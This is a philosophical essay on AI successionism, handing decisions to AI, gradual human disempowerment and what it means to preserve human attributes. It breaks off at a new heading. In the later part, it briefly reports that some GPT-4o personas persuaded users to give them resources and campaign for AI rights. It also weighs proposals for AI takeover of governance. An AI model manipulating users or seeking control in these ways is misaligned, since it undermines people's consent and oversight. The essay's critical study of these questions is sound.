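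Successionists often compare AI systems to children. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children", and Hong (2026), in *‘It will inherit your thoughts’*, reports that Musk told SpaceX employees they would be the "parents" of the AI model Grok. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that making such beings could give our lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. This may be a good reason to create them, but it doesn't justify replacing existing people or ceasing to have human children.

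Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, thinks the label "AI successionism" draws attention away from a much larger group, the many people in Silicon Valley who want posthumans, meaning radically transformed or uploaded human beings, to take over, rather than newly built machines. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* quotes a 2017 blog post by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman wrote that people could either be the bootloader and "fade into an evolutionary tree branch" or work out how to merge with machines. Either course could leave no *Homo sapiens* alive, so Torres is right that the label covers only part of what should worry people who care about the species.

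Some people who hope for posthumans also want ordinary humans to live alongside them. Torres finds this implausible, because posthumans would have no use for us and would want the resources we consume. Torres may be right, since people have wiped out many animals by taking their land. But it is unfair to say that people who sincerely hope for coexistence want humanity to die out, even if they have misjudged the future.

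Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), asks why successionism spreads, whether or not it is true. He thinks people who build AI are under strain because they know the arguments that it could be disastrous but also want to see themselves as good. Successionism relieves this strain by letting them see themselves as heroes. It also consoles people who are sad about becoming obsolete and attracts those who want to be on the winning side.

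One reader objected that it is bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a very similar essay about people who worry about AI safety. The objection is fair. Kulveit believes successionism is false and dangerous, but its appeal to anxious engineers is not evidence that it is false. His account still gives those who find its conclusion comforting a reason to check the argument for it carefully.

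### Whether the attributes are all that matters

Successionists are probably right that humanity is valuable because people think, love and create. But G. A. Cohen thought we have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when something equally valuable could replace it. If he was right, the end of humanity would be a loss even if our successors also thought, loved and created.

Shiller thinks our attachment to our species is understandable but has no weighty justification, and he compares it to bias in favour of one's own sex or race. Someone who agrees with Cohen can answer that she is not asking for special treatment for humanity, because her reason for protecting it also applies to an ancient forest, a dying language or an existing machine civilization.

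Shiller also offers a compromise. If the existence of a species has value, he suggests, a token number of humans in small communities would be enough to preserve it, and machines could have nearly everything else. *Homo sapiens* would survive, but much of human culture would be lost, because a few villages could not maintain seven thousand languages, an opera house or a football league.

*Why I am not a successionist*, an online essay, defends a preference for our own descendants by comparing two imagined futures for chimpanzees. In the first, the apes gradually evolve into human beings. In the second, they raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilize the apes and take over the planet. Most people will feel that the apes have lost something in the second case, however good the llamas are. But sterilizing the apes is wrong in itself, so we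 can't be sure that the feeling is about descent. If the apes had chosen to stop breeding, their extinction would seem less bad, though perhaps still sad.

Cohen's view still allows humanity to be replaced by something much better, and Shiller hopes for a permanent utopia. But Cohen's view would not allow replacement by successors who were only slightly better than we are.

### Imitation and consciousness

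Machines might only imitate our attributes. The researcher who spoke to Samuel took comfort in the fact that AI systems learn from human writing. But a library also contains human writing, and it would not carry on human love if no one were left to read it.

In *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça propose humanoid AI successors, but only as a fallback in case something like runaway climate change or a pandemic wipes out humanity, which they would consider a tragedy. Alexandre Erler, in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), questions whether the fallback would work. A rogue superintelligence that killed us might also take the computing power the successors needed, and a friendly AI strong enough to protect the successors could presumably have protected people too. These objections don't apply to a pandemic, though Erler also raises the worry that the effort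 would be better spent on preventing extinction.

On Erler's reading, Lavazza and Vilaça allow that a successor might continue a human being's mental life without being conscious. Many philosophers think that a chain of memories, beliefs and desires makes someone the same person over time. If a machine could have all of these without feeling anything, a woman might survive the death of her body as an unconscious machine. If knowledge, skill and finished work are good for people whether or not they enjoy them, her new existence might even go well for her.

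Erler doubts that machines could carry on what is valuable in humanity. He thinks, surely rightly, that few of us would want extra years in a condition like a sleepwalker's, even if we used them to master the piano or finish a novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He then imagines a world full of unconscious systems like AlphaZero, a game-playing program, each advancing some science or art with nobody aware of it. The philosopher G. E. Moore, who argued in 1903 that a beautiful world is better than an ugly one even if no one ever sees either, might have found some value in that world, but nobody in it would enjoy a meal or be glad to see a friend.

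The case for replacement therefore depends heavily on whether the successors would be conscious. Shiller says it is very reasonable to doubt that we could know this, but he warns his opponents not to rely on that doubt, because better science might one day remove it. They would then still have to say whether conscious machines should replace us.

### Whether one missing part could ruin the rest

Consciousness might not be enough, either. In Alexander's optimistic story about our successors, robots with recognisable hopes and dreams live beside humans for a while and then settle the galaxy. They remember us fondly, quarrel about politics and build monuments, and their art is as far beyond us as *Ulysses* would be beyond a caveman. In his pessimistic story, an unconscious AI kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips, including every record of human history.

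Alexander expects something between the two if nobody works to improve the outcome. He would judge it by whether the AIs were conscious, whether they were separate individuals or something more like a hive mind, and whether they cared about art, science and philosophy. Almost any AI would study physics, because physics is useful for almost any goal. But music may be an accident of how human brains work, and an AI trained ruthlessly for some other purpose might have no interest in it.

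Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about superintelligent AI, would expect many of the in-between futures to be nearly worthless. In *Value Is Fragile* (2009), he argued that losing one component of human values could ruin the rest. For example, a mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another example is a civilization that makes real discoveries but has nobody in it to enjoy them.

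His claim makes sense if the parts of a good future multiply rather than add, a model that Forethought's *Better Futures* also considers. Suppose there are ten parts, each scored from 0 to 1. Successors who score 0.9 on every part average 0.9, and so do successors who score 1 on nine parts and 0 on the tenth. But the product of the scores is about 0.35 in the first case and 0 in the second.

Ordinary lives don't seem to work like this. A man with no sense of humour can still be a devoted father and a fine carpenter, and nobody would call his life worthless. Yudkowsky could reply that the man lives among other people and has no power to remake the world to suit himself, whereas a superintelligence might have that power. If so, much depends on whether one system controls everything, because a galaxy of many different successors could survive the loss of humour in some of them.

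The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a further difficulty in his 2024 essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Humans also differ in their values, and might differ much more if each had enormous power and a long time to reflect. If small differences in values can ruin the future, we should fear our neighbours' ideal worlds as well as the machines'. The claim that value is fragile therefore gives us less reason to prefer human descendants than it first seems. Human descendants would still have one advantage, because children pick up attributes nobody has thought to write down. AI systems that learn from human writing may pick up some of these too, but only those that left traces in the text.

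Fragility is also a problem for the plan to keep our virtues and drop our faults. Dietrich considers the objection that machines that started with a purely scientific outlook might never feel the awe that leads people to art and science, because they would never have seen the sun as a god or thunder as Thor's hammer. He replies that the unsolved problems of philosophy would fill them with wonder. Perhaps they would, but other cases look harder. It is difficult to see how someone could love her brother and not feel the pain of grief when he died.

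Shiller answers that designers could give machines whatever imperfections were good for them. He thinks it very unlikely that humans already have the best mixture. He is probably right, but designers could know that the mixture can be improved without knowing how to improve it. If machines replaced us and the designers had left something out, nobody who had known what humans were like would be there to notice.

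### A 1 per cent chance of consciousness

Some people will say that the possible gain is large enough to justify the risk. Suppose the machines would be 100 times as numerous as the people they replaced. If they are conscious, each is as well off as a person would have been, and if they are not, they have no welfare at all. Let the total welfare of the human future be 1, and let *p* be the chance that the machines are conscious. The expected welfare of the machine future, meaning its welfare weighted by how likely it is, is:

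100 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 100*p*

This is greater than 1 whenever *p* is above 1 per cent. At 2 per cent the machine future scores 2, twice as much as the human one. Anyone who goes by the total would then have to replace humanity with machines that are 98 per cent likely to feel nothing.

Hardly anyone would agree to that. The arithmetic is correct, so those who refuse must reject at least one of the assumptions behind it.

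| Assumption | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Only total welfare counts | If average welfare counts instead, extra machines that are no happier than people add nothing |
| The end of humanity is not a loss in itself | If it is a loss of 9, *p* must exceed 10 per cent; if it is a loss of 99 or more, no chance is high enough |
| Conscious machines would be well off | If they are equally likely to be as miserable as people would have been happy, their expected welfare is 0 |
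| We should take any gamble with a high enough expected gain | We may refuse a 98 per cent risk of losing everything |
| We have to decide now | We could find out whether the machines are conscious first |
| Humans and machines can't share | We could keep some resources and give them the rest |

Shiller could accept some of these changes, since he wants our successors to have much better lives than ours, not merely to be more numerous. Ten times as many machines, each ten times as well off, would also give the example's factor of 100. He thinks it extreme to deny that we owe much to future generations, so he would not avoid the result by ignoring beings who don't yet exist.

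The last two assumptions are the easiest to give up, because even someone who cares only about total welfare has a reason to wait. Suppose scientists could find a reliable test for consciousness within a century, and that the future will last a million years. Waiting a century would lose only one ten-thousandth of that future. If *p* is 2 per cent, using the test gives us a 2 per cent chance of a future worth almost 100 and a 98 per cent chance of keeping the human future, worth 1. The expected total is almost 3, compared with 2 for replacing humanity at once. Kulveit accepts that some later version of humanity may want to hand over to AI, but thinks people could first become much wiser, individually and together.

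Sharing would reduce the expected total welfare very little. If people kept 1 per cent of the resources and machines had the rest, the expected total at *p* = 2 per cent would be 1.99 instead of 2. The reduction would always be less than 1 per cent, however likely the machines were to be conscious. Someone who cared mainly about total welfare would need to give humanity's survival only a little weight of its own to accept this loss. And if machines could live around other stars, people might keep the whole Earth and still leave them almost everything else.

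### People who refuse

None of these calculations includes anyone's right to refuse to be replaced. Alexander says that part of him would still resist replacement even if AIs had all the attributes he asks for. He imagines a fleet of aliens coming to kill us and take the Earth's resources. They are conscious individuals, more advanced than we are, with hopes of their own. He would still want us to defeat them if we could, and bets that even Page would agree. Bernard Williams appealed to loyalty, but Alexander appeals to the rights to life, liberty and property, which could also protect peaceful aliens from us.

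Shiller agrees that nobody should force replacement on people who are alive now, and he would not bar anyone from having natural children. But it is hard to see how a voluntary plan for human extinction could succeed, because practically everyone would have to agree to it, generation after generation. If 1 per cent of the world's 8.3 billion people refused, about 83 million would remain, roughly the population of Germany. If they kept having families of ordinary size, humanity would not die out. The Amish in North America, who are already selective about technology, have been doubling in number about every twenty years.

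Most people seem unlikely to accept successionism, the view that AI should replace humanity. Torres claims that almost nobody wants superintelligent AI to take over. That claim is rhetoric, not a survey result, but Kulveit is probably right that most people want their children to inherit the future. Kulveit thinks successionists could get their way mainly by force or trickery.

Even widespread agreement to make way for machines might not be genuine. Kulveit warns against mistaking progress in persuasion for progress in moral philosophy. Some of the characters that GPT-4o adopted in ChatGPT had already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, and he expects later systems to be far better at manipulation. Consent that machines obtained by manipulation would count for very little. People who consented freely could not complain of being wronged, but they could still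 be mistaken, for instance about whether their successors felt anything.

People can also share the world with machines without giving it up to them. Carlsmith begins his essays with Timothy Treadwell, who lived affectionately among grizzly bears in Alaska until a bear killed and ate him in 2003. Carlsmith concludes that treating a strange mind gently does not make it safe. But he thinks a dangerous mind may matter morally, and he hopes that people and AIs with different values can find fair ways to live together, as people who disagree deeply already do. If we create conscious machines, we may well owe them a decent life, but we would not be obliged to let them replace us.

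## Whether survival is enough if human attributes are lost

People who refuse to let machines replace them could still lose much of what they hoped to keep. They might survive safely but without reason, love, self-government or whatever else had made survival seem worth fighting for. Technology could alter them until they lost these attributes. Or they could keep all their present capacities but stop using them for anything that matters, because machines did the important work better.

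### Factor X and the designed child

Most of the debate about altering people concerns genetic engineering and drugs, which a superintelligent AI could make far more powerful. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama asked what is left of a person once we set aside everything accidental, such as skin colour, wealth and talent. He called the remainder Factor X and thought it entitles everyone to the same basic respect. For him, it was the way reason, language and emotion come together in a whole human being, rather than any one of them alone. He feared that engineers who removed one part would damage others. In a 2004 article, he suggested that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love either.

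Fukuyama never explained how much of the combination could change before Factor X disappeared. Nick Bostrom replied in "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005) that dignity depends on what we are and could become, not on where we came from. To a hunter-gatherer, people who read, fly and live in cities might already look posthuman, yet we don't think we have less dignity than our ancestors. Bostrom also denied that Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* is a warning against enhancement, since its rulers deliberately stunt people's minds. So he and Fukuyama would both object to a future in which people survived without their human attributes, but they disagree about whether enhancement would lead to one.

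The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas had a different objection, which applies even if the improvements work. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), he argued that a child whose parents had selected her genes might be unable to see herself as the author of her own life. A girl can rebel against piano lessons, but she can't argue with a decision her parents built into her body before she was born. Habermas made an exception for preventing severe disease, because we can presume the child would agree.

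Nobody chooses her own genes, and Bostrom pointed out that health, intelligence and self-control open more paths in life than they close. This is a good answer to the charge that a designed child would have fewer options, but a weaker one to Habermas's concern about equality, because genes that come by chance were not chosen by another person. Nobody has yet been able to test whether designed children would feel diminished.

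The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement, which would raise our abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that what is valuable for members of one species may not be valuable for members of another. A mother whose mind ran a thousand times faster than her daughter's might find talking with her unbearably slow. Bostrom could say that the mother would have better conversations with other enhanced people, but a mother who loves her daughter would not accept that as a fair exchange.

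### A series of small changes

Radical change could also arrive in steps so small that nobody objects. Suppose each generation takes a treatment that reduces its capacity for grief by a tenth, and its children inherit the reduced capacity. The first generation still cries at funerals but recovers a little sooner, and is glad it took the treatment. So is every later generation. The capacity falls below half its original level at the seventh treatment. About six hundred years after the first treatment, the twenty-second brings it below a tenth, and a man can enjoy a dinner party on the day his wife dies.

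The first generation would be appalled by that dinner party. They approved of the first step, and their children approved of the second, but that doesn't mean the first generation would approve of the twenty-second. Each generation's approval of its own step therefore can't show that the result is good.

The first generation's horror doesn't show that the result is bad, either. An English villager in 1400 would have been appalled to learn that heretics would one day go unpunished and women would vote, and most of us think he would have been wrong. But people came to accept religious toleration partly because they heard arguments for it, which the villager could also have understood. In the grief example, the treatment changes people's minds without argument, by weakening the feeling they would need to appreciate what they had lost. Their approval is therefore poor evidence that the treatment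 is good for them.

So we can tell the two kinds of series apart by asking whether each step leaves people able to understand the objections to it. A treatment that improved memory might pass this test. The test doesn't assume that people now grieve exactly the right amount, an assumption that would be hard to defend against Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. Someone can doubt that we grieve the ideal amount and still think that almost no grief would be too little.

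Some critics doubt that we can judge the end of such a series. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, a New Atlantis essay on Moravec and other enthusiasts for machine successors, compares us to a lemur-like ancestor that could not have imagined a good human life and would be terrified by ours. We probably have more in common with that animal than our machine descendants would have with us, so any claim that their world would be better is a projection of our own wishes. The same objection applies to any claim that it would be worse.

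In *How to Prevent the Coming Inhuman Future*, Hoel tries to set a limit with what he calls the Shakespeare Test. The test is whether a future civilization still contains aspects of life that Shakespeare wrote about, and whether its members could still appreciate him. He thinks that if the plays meant nothing to them, something terrible must have happened to families, lovers and enemies. He also holds that we can't make moral judgements about inhuman futures, yet he calls several of them horrors, which seems inconsistent.

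The test is a useful warning of loss, and the people at the dinner party would probably fail it, since they could not make much sense of King Lear carrying his dead daughter. But people could also fail it because they had changed for the better. If they lost the capacity for murderous jealousy, *Othello* might puzzle them, but that would matter far less than saving the women whom jealous men now kill.

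### What Pope Leo thinks we must not lose

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching), Pope Leo XIV (2026) takes up the alteration of human beings. He adopts Pope Francis's phrase "technocratic paradigm" for the habit of letting efficiency, control and profit alone shape our decisions. Under the heading "What must not be lost", he asks what it means to safeguard our humanity. He worries less about particular misuses of AI than about the belief that a good life means having more, being less weak and controlling everything. People who accept this belief may start to see themselves as projects to optimize.

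Leo thinks it is always a mistake to treat one part of human life as the measure of all the rest. He thinks intelligence can crowd out affection, will, commitment and relationships, just as one species can upset the balance of an ecosystem by expanding at the expense of the others. He would judge a civilization by the care it offers. People learn to care for others by doing it, such as by reading stories to a child or keeping an old person company.

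He then distinguishes transhumanism, which aims to enhance human beings through technology, from posthumanism, whose radical proponents look forward to hybrids of humans and machines and a new stage of evolution. He worries that once people think of humanity as something to perfect or surpass, they will more easily regard some lives as less worthy and demand sacrifices from the most vulnerable. He doesn't object to technology as such.

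Leo also defends human limits. He argues that illness, old age and failure are more than defects to correct, because compassion and generosity often grow out of them. He supports relieving suffering but thinks that eliminating it would also extinguish love and desire. He concludes that humanity must never be "replaced or surpassed", and identifies its essence as the capacity for relationship and love. He recommends the grace of God to those who want to be more than human, because he believes it fulfils human nature without abolishing it.

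Some of this depends on Christian belief, since only someone who believes in God can accept that grace completes our nature or that weakness opens us to him. The word "never" also seems to depend on religious belief, because a secular reader might agree that humanity is precious and still think something could one day justify surpassing it.

Other parts of Leo's argument don't depend on faith. An atheist can agree that children learn to care by caring, and the history of eugenics is evidence that plans to improve the species can endanger people whom the planners consider inferior. The claim about suffering is partly true whatever one believes, because love is hard to separate from grief. But many limits aren't connected to love in this way. Nurses showed great kindness to polio patients, but we don't want polio back. Leo doesn't say how to tell which limits we need, but the contrast between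 grief and polio suggests that we should keep a limit if something good would be impossible without it, and not merely because people have responded well to it.

### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose influence over their own future without any change to their bodies or brains. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without any AI system seizing power.

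"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, cultures and governments serve human beings as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them can run without human work. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, and would have much less reason to do so if its revenue came from AI companies. In the United States, payment for labour has made up about 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If machines did the work, most of the money now paid for labour would stop going to workers, who would have less to spend and no power to strike.

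Losses in one area would then cause losses in others. Companies that profit from replacing people could spend some of that money on changing laws and public opinion, which would help them replace more people. Employers and students might also stop investing in a skill once they expected machines to acquire it. People would then get worse at the work, and machines would take it over sooner.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford land, energy or food, from relative disempowerment, in which they stay rich but have less and less control over what happens. They consider relative disempowerment an enormous loss even if nobody's living standards fall. It is also the better test of whether survival is enough, because absolute disempowerment threatens survival itself.

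The mechanism is plausible, but it is less clear how far it would go. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Oil-dependent states offer a partial comparison. Many are autocracies, as the argument would predict, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that people build in advance may hold. However, Norway still needs workers and soldiers, which a fully automated state would not.

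Dean Ball's *The Silent Consensus*, published in Hyperdimensional, describes the same pressure within a single company. If AI systems run the business better than its human managers, and human involvement only slows it down, the managers have a strong incentive to hand over control. Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, thinks many people in technology quietly expect this to happen everywhere and to end human primacy. He doesn't see this future as positive.

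### Vallor on "superhuman" AI

People may give up decisions because of how they think about themselves, as well as because of competition. Vallor (2024) argues in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* that calling AI "superhuman" teaches us to undervalue human agency. At a conference in 2023, Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system with no conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster.

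Calling a chess program "superhuman" at chess is harmless, because no one takes it to mean that the program is more than human. Vallor objects when people go on to claim that the machine surpasses us as a whole, because that comparison leaves out everything except fast and accurate problem-solving. A nurse who hears that the hospital's software is superhuman may stop trusting her sense that a patient is frightened, even though the software was never designed to notice fear.

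Her argument doesn't depend on how capable the machines are, so their large gains in capability since 2024 don't weaken it. It depends more on her claim that they feel nothing, which she states with more confidence than the evidence supports. But even if AI systems were conscious and wise, we would still have to ask whether people lose anything by letting them decide.

### Handing over the decisions

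Teslo thinks humanity would lose a great deal by handing control to AI, even if it survived in comfort. A few weeks after moving to San Francisco, she wrote that many people there regard such a "handover" as one of the better outcomes. Humanity's direction would no longer be "ours to decide". She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean then, or when most of humanity would have consented to the change. She also finds no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another. She warns that even the futures people imagine as good may preserve far less of what we love about being human than we expect.

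She was partly answering Scott Alexander, who defends handover in Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*. He says handover differs from successionism because it is meant to serve human interests. He sees the state as a service provider and thinks that if robots would make better legislators, we should automate legislation as we would rubbish collection. In one of his milder proposals, each person has an AI representative that votes as that person would if they were better informed and had thousands of hours to negotiate, and they can overrule it.

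The comparison with rubbish collection works for some of what governments do, such as processing tax returns, which few people would miss. But a town that buys a robot to collect its rubbish still decides how much to spend on it and whether to recycle. In the boldest versions of handover, the machine would make those decisions as well. Alexander's personal representatives are much easier to accept, because people could still argue, change their minds and overrule them.

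*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a guest essay for Forethought, proposes that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because they could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to keep up with a rapidly changing world. It argues that every past society has made terrible moral mistakes, such as slavery and torture, so it would be suspicious if ours had made none. The AIs should therefore not simply apply today's values, but think hard about ethics and change their minds when they find good reasons to.

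The handoff would require strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly scheming, are excellent at philosophy, change their preferences only in response to reasons, and won't fix their present values forever. They should be intelligent enough for the decisions and should first have proved themselves on smaller ones, such as those involved in running a company.

The essay responds to the worry about disenfranchising human beings with three arguments. Most future minds may be digital, and reserving power for humans could disenfranchise far more of them. People could also keep the solar system and let AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Finally, taking part in decisions may matter only because it leads to better ones. For example, we don't think people who know nothing about cancer should vote on which treatments to develop.

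Bentham's Bulldog also rejects a compromise in which AIs advise and people decide, because letting a beginner veto the moves of a chess player as strong as Magnus Carlsen would not improve his play. But chess has an agreed aim, whereas people also have to decide what to aim for. If a village must choose between building a road and keeping a wood, an adviser can predict the traffic and count the birds, but the choice also depends on what kind of place the villagers want to live in. Bentham's Bulldog would reply that there may be a correct answer to that question too, and that a wiser mind is more likely to find it. That may be true of a question like whether to allow slavery, but it is much less convincing for the road, where either choice may be reasonable and it matters that the villagers make it themselves.

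One reader who replied to the essay at Forethought raised the practical objection that it would be hard to verify that an AI is safe to trust for ever. Bentham's Bulldog suggests making an early handoff reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. But people could take power back only if they still knew how to govern. A reader's comment on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* points out that a successful handoff would hide the loss of this ability. As long as the AIs governed well, nothing would reveal that people no longer could, and keeping them in practice would look like a waste of money.

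Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejects handing control to AI. In a statement quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Being Against Handoverism*, he argues that autocrats have always promised better and faster decisions than democracy, and that we should refuse the same offer from an AI, even if its decisions really were better and faster. Mowshowitz confirms that this matches Amodei's other public statements, but he doubts that any AI company knows how people could stay in charge of superintelligent systems. He considers every alternative to a handover worse, except not building such systems.

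### A people that decides nothing important

Suppose ten million people live on an island that an AI governs extremely well. They are safe, healthy and as intelligent as anyone today. Any of them could learn to run a hospital or write a law, though the AI does all such work. They fall in love, bring up children, play football and tell jokes, but they can't change how the island is run.

The islanders are a difficult case for both views. They may be better off than any people in history by the standard Bentham's Bulldog uses, but they have lost the self-government that Teslo values.

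Her side has to explain what any particular islander has lost. In a democracy of ten million, one person's vote almost never changes the result, and another reader at Forethought remarked that power in any large democracy is spread so thinly that an individual has almost none. But people can do something together that none of them does alone. If a recording replaces a choir of two hundred, no singer loses much, since the audience could barely hear any one voice, but the choir has stopped singing. Likewise, the islanders have stopped governing themselves, although none of them ever governed the island alone.

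The other side has to explain why people hesitate even when the results are guaranteed. *Co získáme a o co přijdeme, když se dobrovolně vzdáme kontroly*, an article in the Czech magazine Respekt, imagines offering Americans a red button. If they press it, they receive new medicines, cheap energy and long lives of luxury, but China becomes an unrivalled power whose affairs they barely understand, and they can never regain control. If good outcomes were all that mattered, they should press the button without hesitation. Some would refuse only because they distrust China, but others would refuse even if they trusted it completely.

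Whether the arrangement is permanent makes a large difference. If the islanders could dismiss the AI at any election and kept re-electing it, they would still be deciding something important. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, argue that a slave with a kind master is not free, because he depends on the master's continuing kindness. People who could not dismiss a benevolent AI seem unfree for the same reason.

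It also matters which decisions the AI makes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably achieve them, and notes that people can lose control at one level while keeping it at another. An islander with no say in the budget can still decide to learn the cello, and practise until she plays well. If the AI also chose her career, her husband and her children's names, she would have lost far more, even if it chose better than she would have. Most people would probably give up control of interest rates much more readily than control of their own lives.

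The islanders therefore have good lives with something important missing. Their situation is far better than extinction and may well be better than life in a badly governed democracy where children die of preventable diseases. But someone who fought for humanity's survival so that people could shape their own future would have reason to be disappointed.

### Attributes that need exercise

This case depends on Aristotle's distinction between having a capacity and exercising it. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he observes that a man can have a virtue while asleep, but that the crowns at the Olympic Games go to those who compete, not to the strongest and most beautiful people present.

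It isn't always better to exercise a capacity. A lifeguard's skill is valuable even if nobody ever gets into difficulty, and everyone hopes she won't need it. Similarly, courage is a response to danger and forgiveness is a response to wrongdoing, but it would be perverse to create danger or wrongdoing so that people could respond well. It would not be a tragedy if AI made the world so safe that people rarely needed courage.

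| Attribute | Value if people have it but never use it |
|---|---|
| Courage, forgiveness, skill in emergencies | Considerable, since it is better not to need them |
| Ability to govern | Some, as a safeguard, but without self-government |
| Reason | Some, as a safeguard, but without understanding or discovery |
| Humour, musical ability | Almost none |
| Love | Almost none, since being able to love someone is not the same as loving her |

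Moral status doesn't depend on whether someone is using their human attributes. A woman under anaesthetic isn't reasoning or loving anyone, but the surgeon must respect her as much as before. If the islanders never exercised their reason again, their activities might lose value, but they would still be people whom it would be wrong to kill.

Capacities also decay. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. When they worked without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop, but the result fits the common experience of losing unused skills. Children are even more vulnerable, because they may never acquire a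 skill that no adult around them uses. After a few generations, disuse might leave the islanders unable to govern, just as alteration would.

The AI could prevent this by giving the islanders practice. Airline pilots train in simulators for emergencies that most of them will never face, and the islanders could similarly hold mock elections and debate imaginary budgets. This would keep them able to take over if the AI failed. But the AI would still govern them, and they would know that nothing depended on their votes.

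## What it would mean to preserve human attributes at all costs

To remain able to govern themselves, the islanders might have to put up with slower hospitals and some badly planned budgets, and many people would think that worthwhile. Saying that human attributes must be preserved "at all costs" goes much further, but the phrase can mean at least four things.

Preserving human attributes at all costs can mean giving them lexical priority, a ranking in which any amount of one value outweighs every amount of another. The name comes from dictionary order, in which "azure" comes before "baby" because of its first letter, whatever letters follow. If human reason has lexical priority, even the smallest gain in reason outweighs any loss of health, freedom or life.

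Someone might instead give reason a very large but finite weight, so that a big enough loss elsewhere could outweigh it. She might also accept a ban on destroying it, whatever the gain, or a duty to promote it by any means, including lies, theft and murder if they work best. Valuing one outcome above all others does not commit a person to such a duty. A mother may care more about her son's life than about anything else in the world and still believe that she must not kill another child for his organs.

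### A million lives for one chance in a billion

Suppose a government could move money from hospitals to shelters where teachers and books would survive a disaster. A million patients would die as a result, but the chance that humanity loses the ability to reason would fall by one in a billion.

Let *V* be the value of human reason, measured in lives. The policy's expected benefit is *V* × 10<sup>−9</sup> and its cost is 10<sup>6</sup> lives, so it is worthwhile only if:

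*V* > 10<sup>6</sup> ÷ 10<sup>−9</sup> = 10<sup>15</sup>

That is about 120,000 times the number of people now alive. It is also ten times the estimate Greaves and MacAskill reproduce for the total number of lives in a million-year future on Earth without digital minds. So a person could value reason as highly as all those lives together and still reject the policy.

| View of human reason | Verdict on the policy |
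|---|---|
| Lexical priority | Worth it, and still worth it if a billion people died |
| Very large finite weight | Worth it only if reason is worth more than 10<sup>15</sup> lives |
| Ban on destroying it | Not required, since keeping the hospitals open destroys nobody's reason |
| Duty to promote it by any means | Required, unless the government could protect reason better in some other way |

Even more strangely, lexical priority would let lives matter only when two options had exactly the same effect on the chance that reason survives. That would hardly ever happen, because nearly everything people do changes that chance slightly. A nurse would have to leave a burned child untreated if spending the hour teaching someone logic would raise the chance by one part in 10<sup>30</sup>.

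A defender could ignore chances below some threshold, such as one in a million. But a government could then make ten thousand decisions that each add slightly less than that to the risk, and it would never count the total increase of almost 1 per cent. Most people who use absolute language probably don't want these consequences. Lavazza and Vilaça, for example, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value, but one can believe this and still reject lexical priority.

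### Two attributes with absolute priority

Most people who want to save reason also want to save love. Suppose a virus will soon destroy both. Doctors have one antidote that protects reason but permanently removes the capacity for love, and another that protects love but permanently removes reason. Nobody can take both. Each antidote sacrifices one attribute, and giving neither lets the virus destroy both. If neither attribute may ever be sacrificed for anything else, the doctors have no permissible choice.

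They could avoid this problem by ranking reason above love. But if that ranking is lexical too, they would have to give up all human love for a one-in-a-billion improvement in the prospects of reason. They could treat reason and love as a single package, but then they would need to know how much of one makes up for a loss of the other, which means giving each a finite weight. Anyone who values several human attributes therefore has to allow some trade-offs between them, even if she allows none with anything else.

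### What an absolute ban permits

Bans conflict much less often, because people can usually obey several at once by doing nothing. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick called such bans side constraints. They limit how a person may pursue her goals, and are not themselves goals. A surgeon who accepts an absolute ban on killing patients may not kill one even to stop a colleague from killing five.

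An absolute ban on destroying human reason would work the same way. It would forbid an official from drugging the water supply to leave everyone unable to think, however happy the drug made them. But it would not permit her to imprison chemists who might one day invent such a drug, and she could also accept an equally absolute ban on imprisoning innocent people.

But a ban on destroying human attributes would not prevent their loss through disuse. If the islanders forget how to govern because they never need to, nobody has destroyed anything. To prevent this, they would need a duty to keep the ability alive, and that duty could be outweighed. For instance, they might spend a great deal on schools, but not let a million patients die for them.

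It is also unclear how a ban applies to risk. The engineers who build a superintelligent system may not want to destroy anyone's ability to reason, but may know there is some chance that the system will. If the ban covers any risk at all, it forbids almost every new technology. If it covers only large risks, people must decide how large, and they will have to consider what taking the risk would achieve.

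### Jonas's imperative

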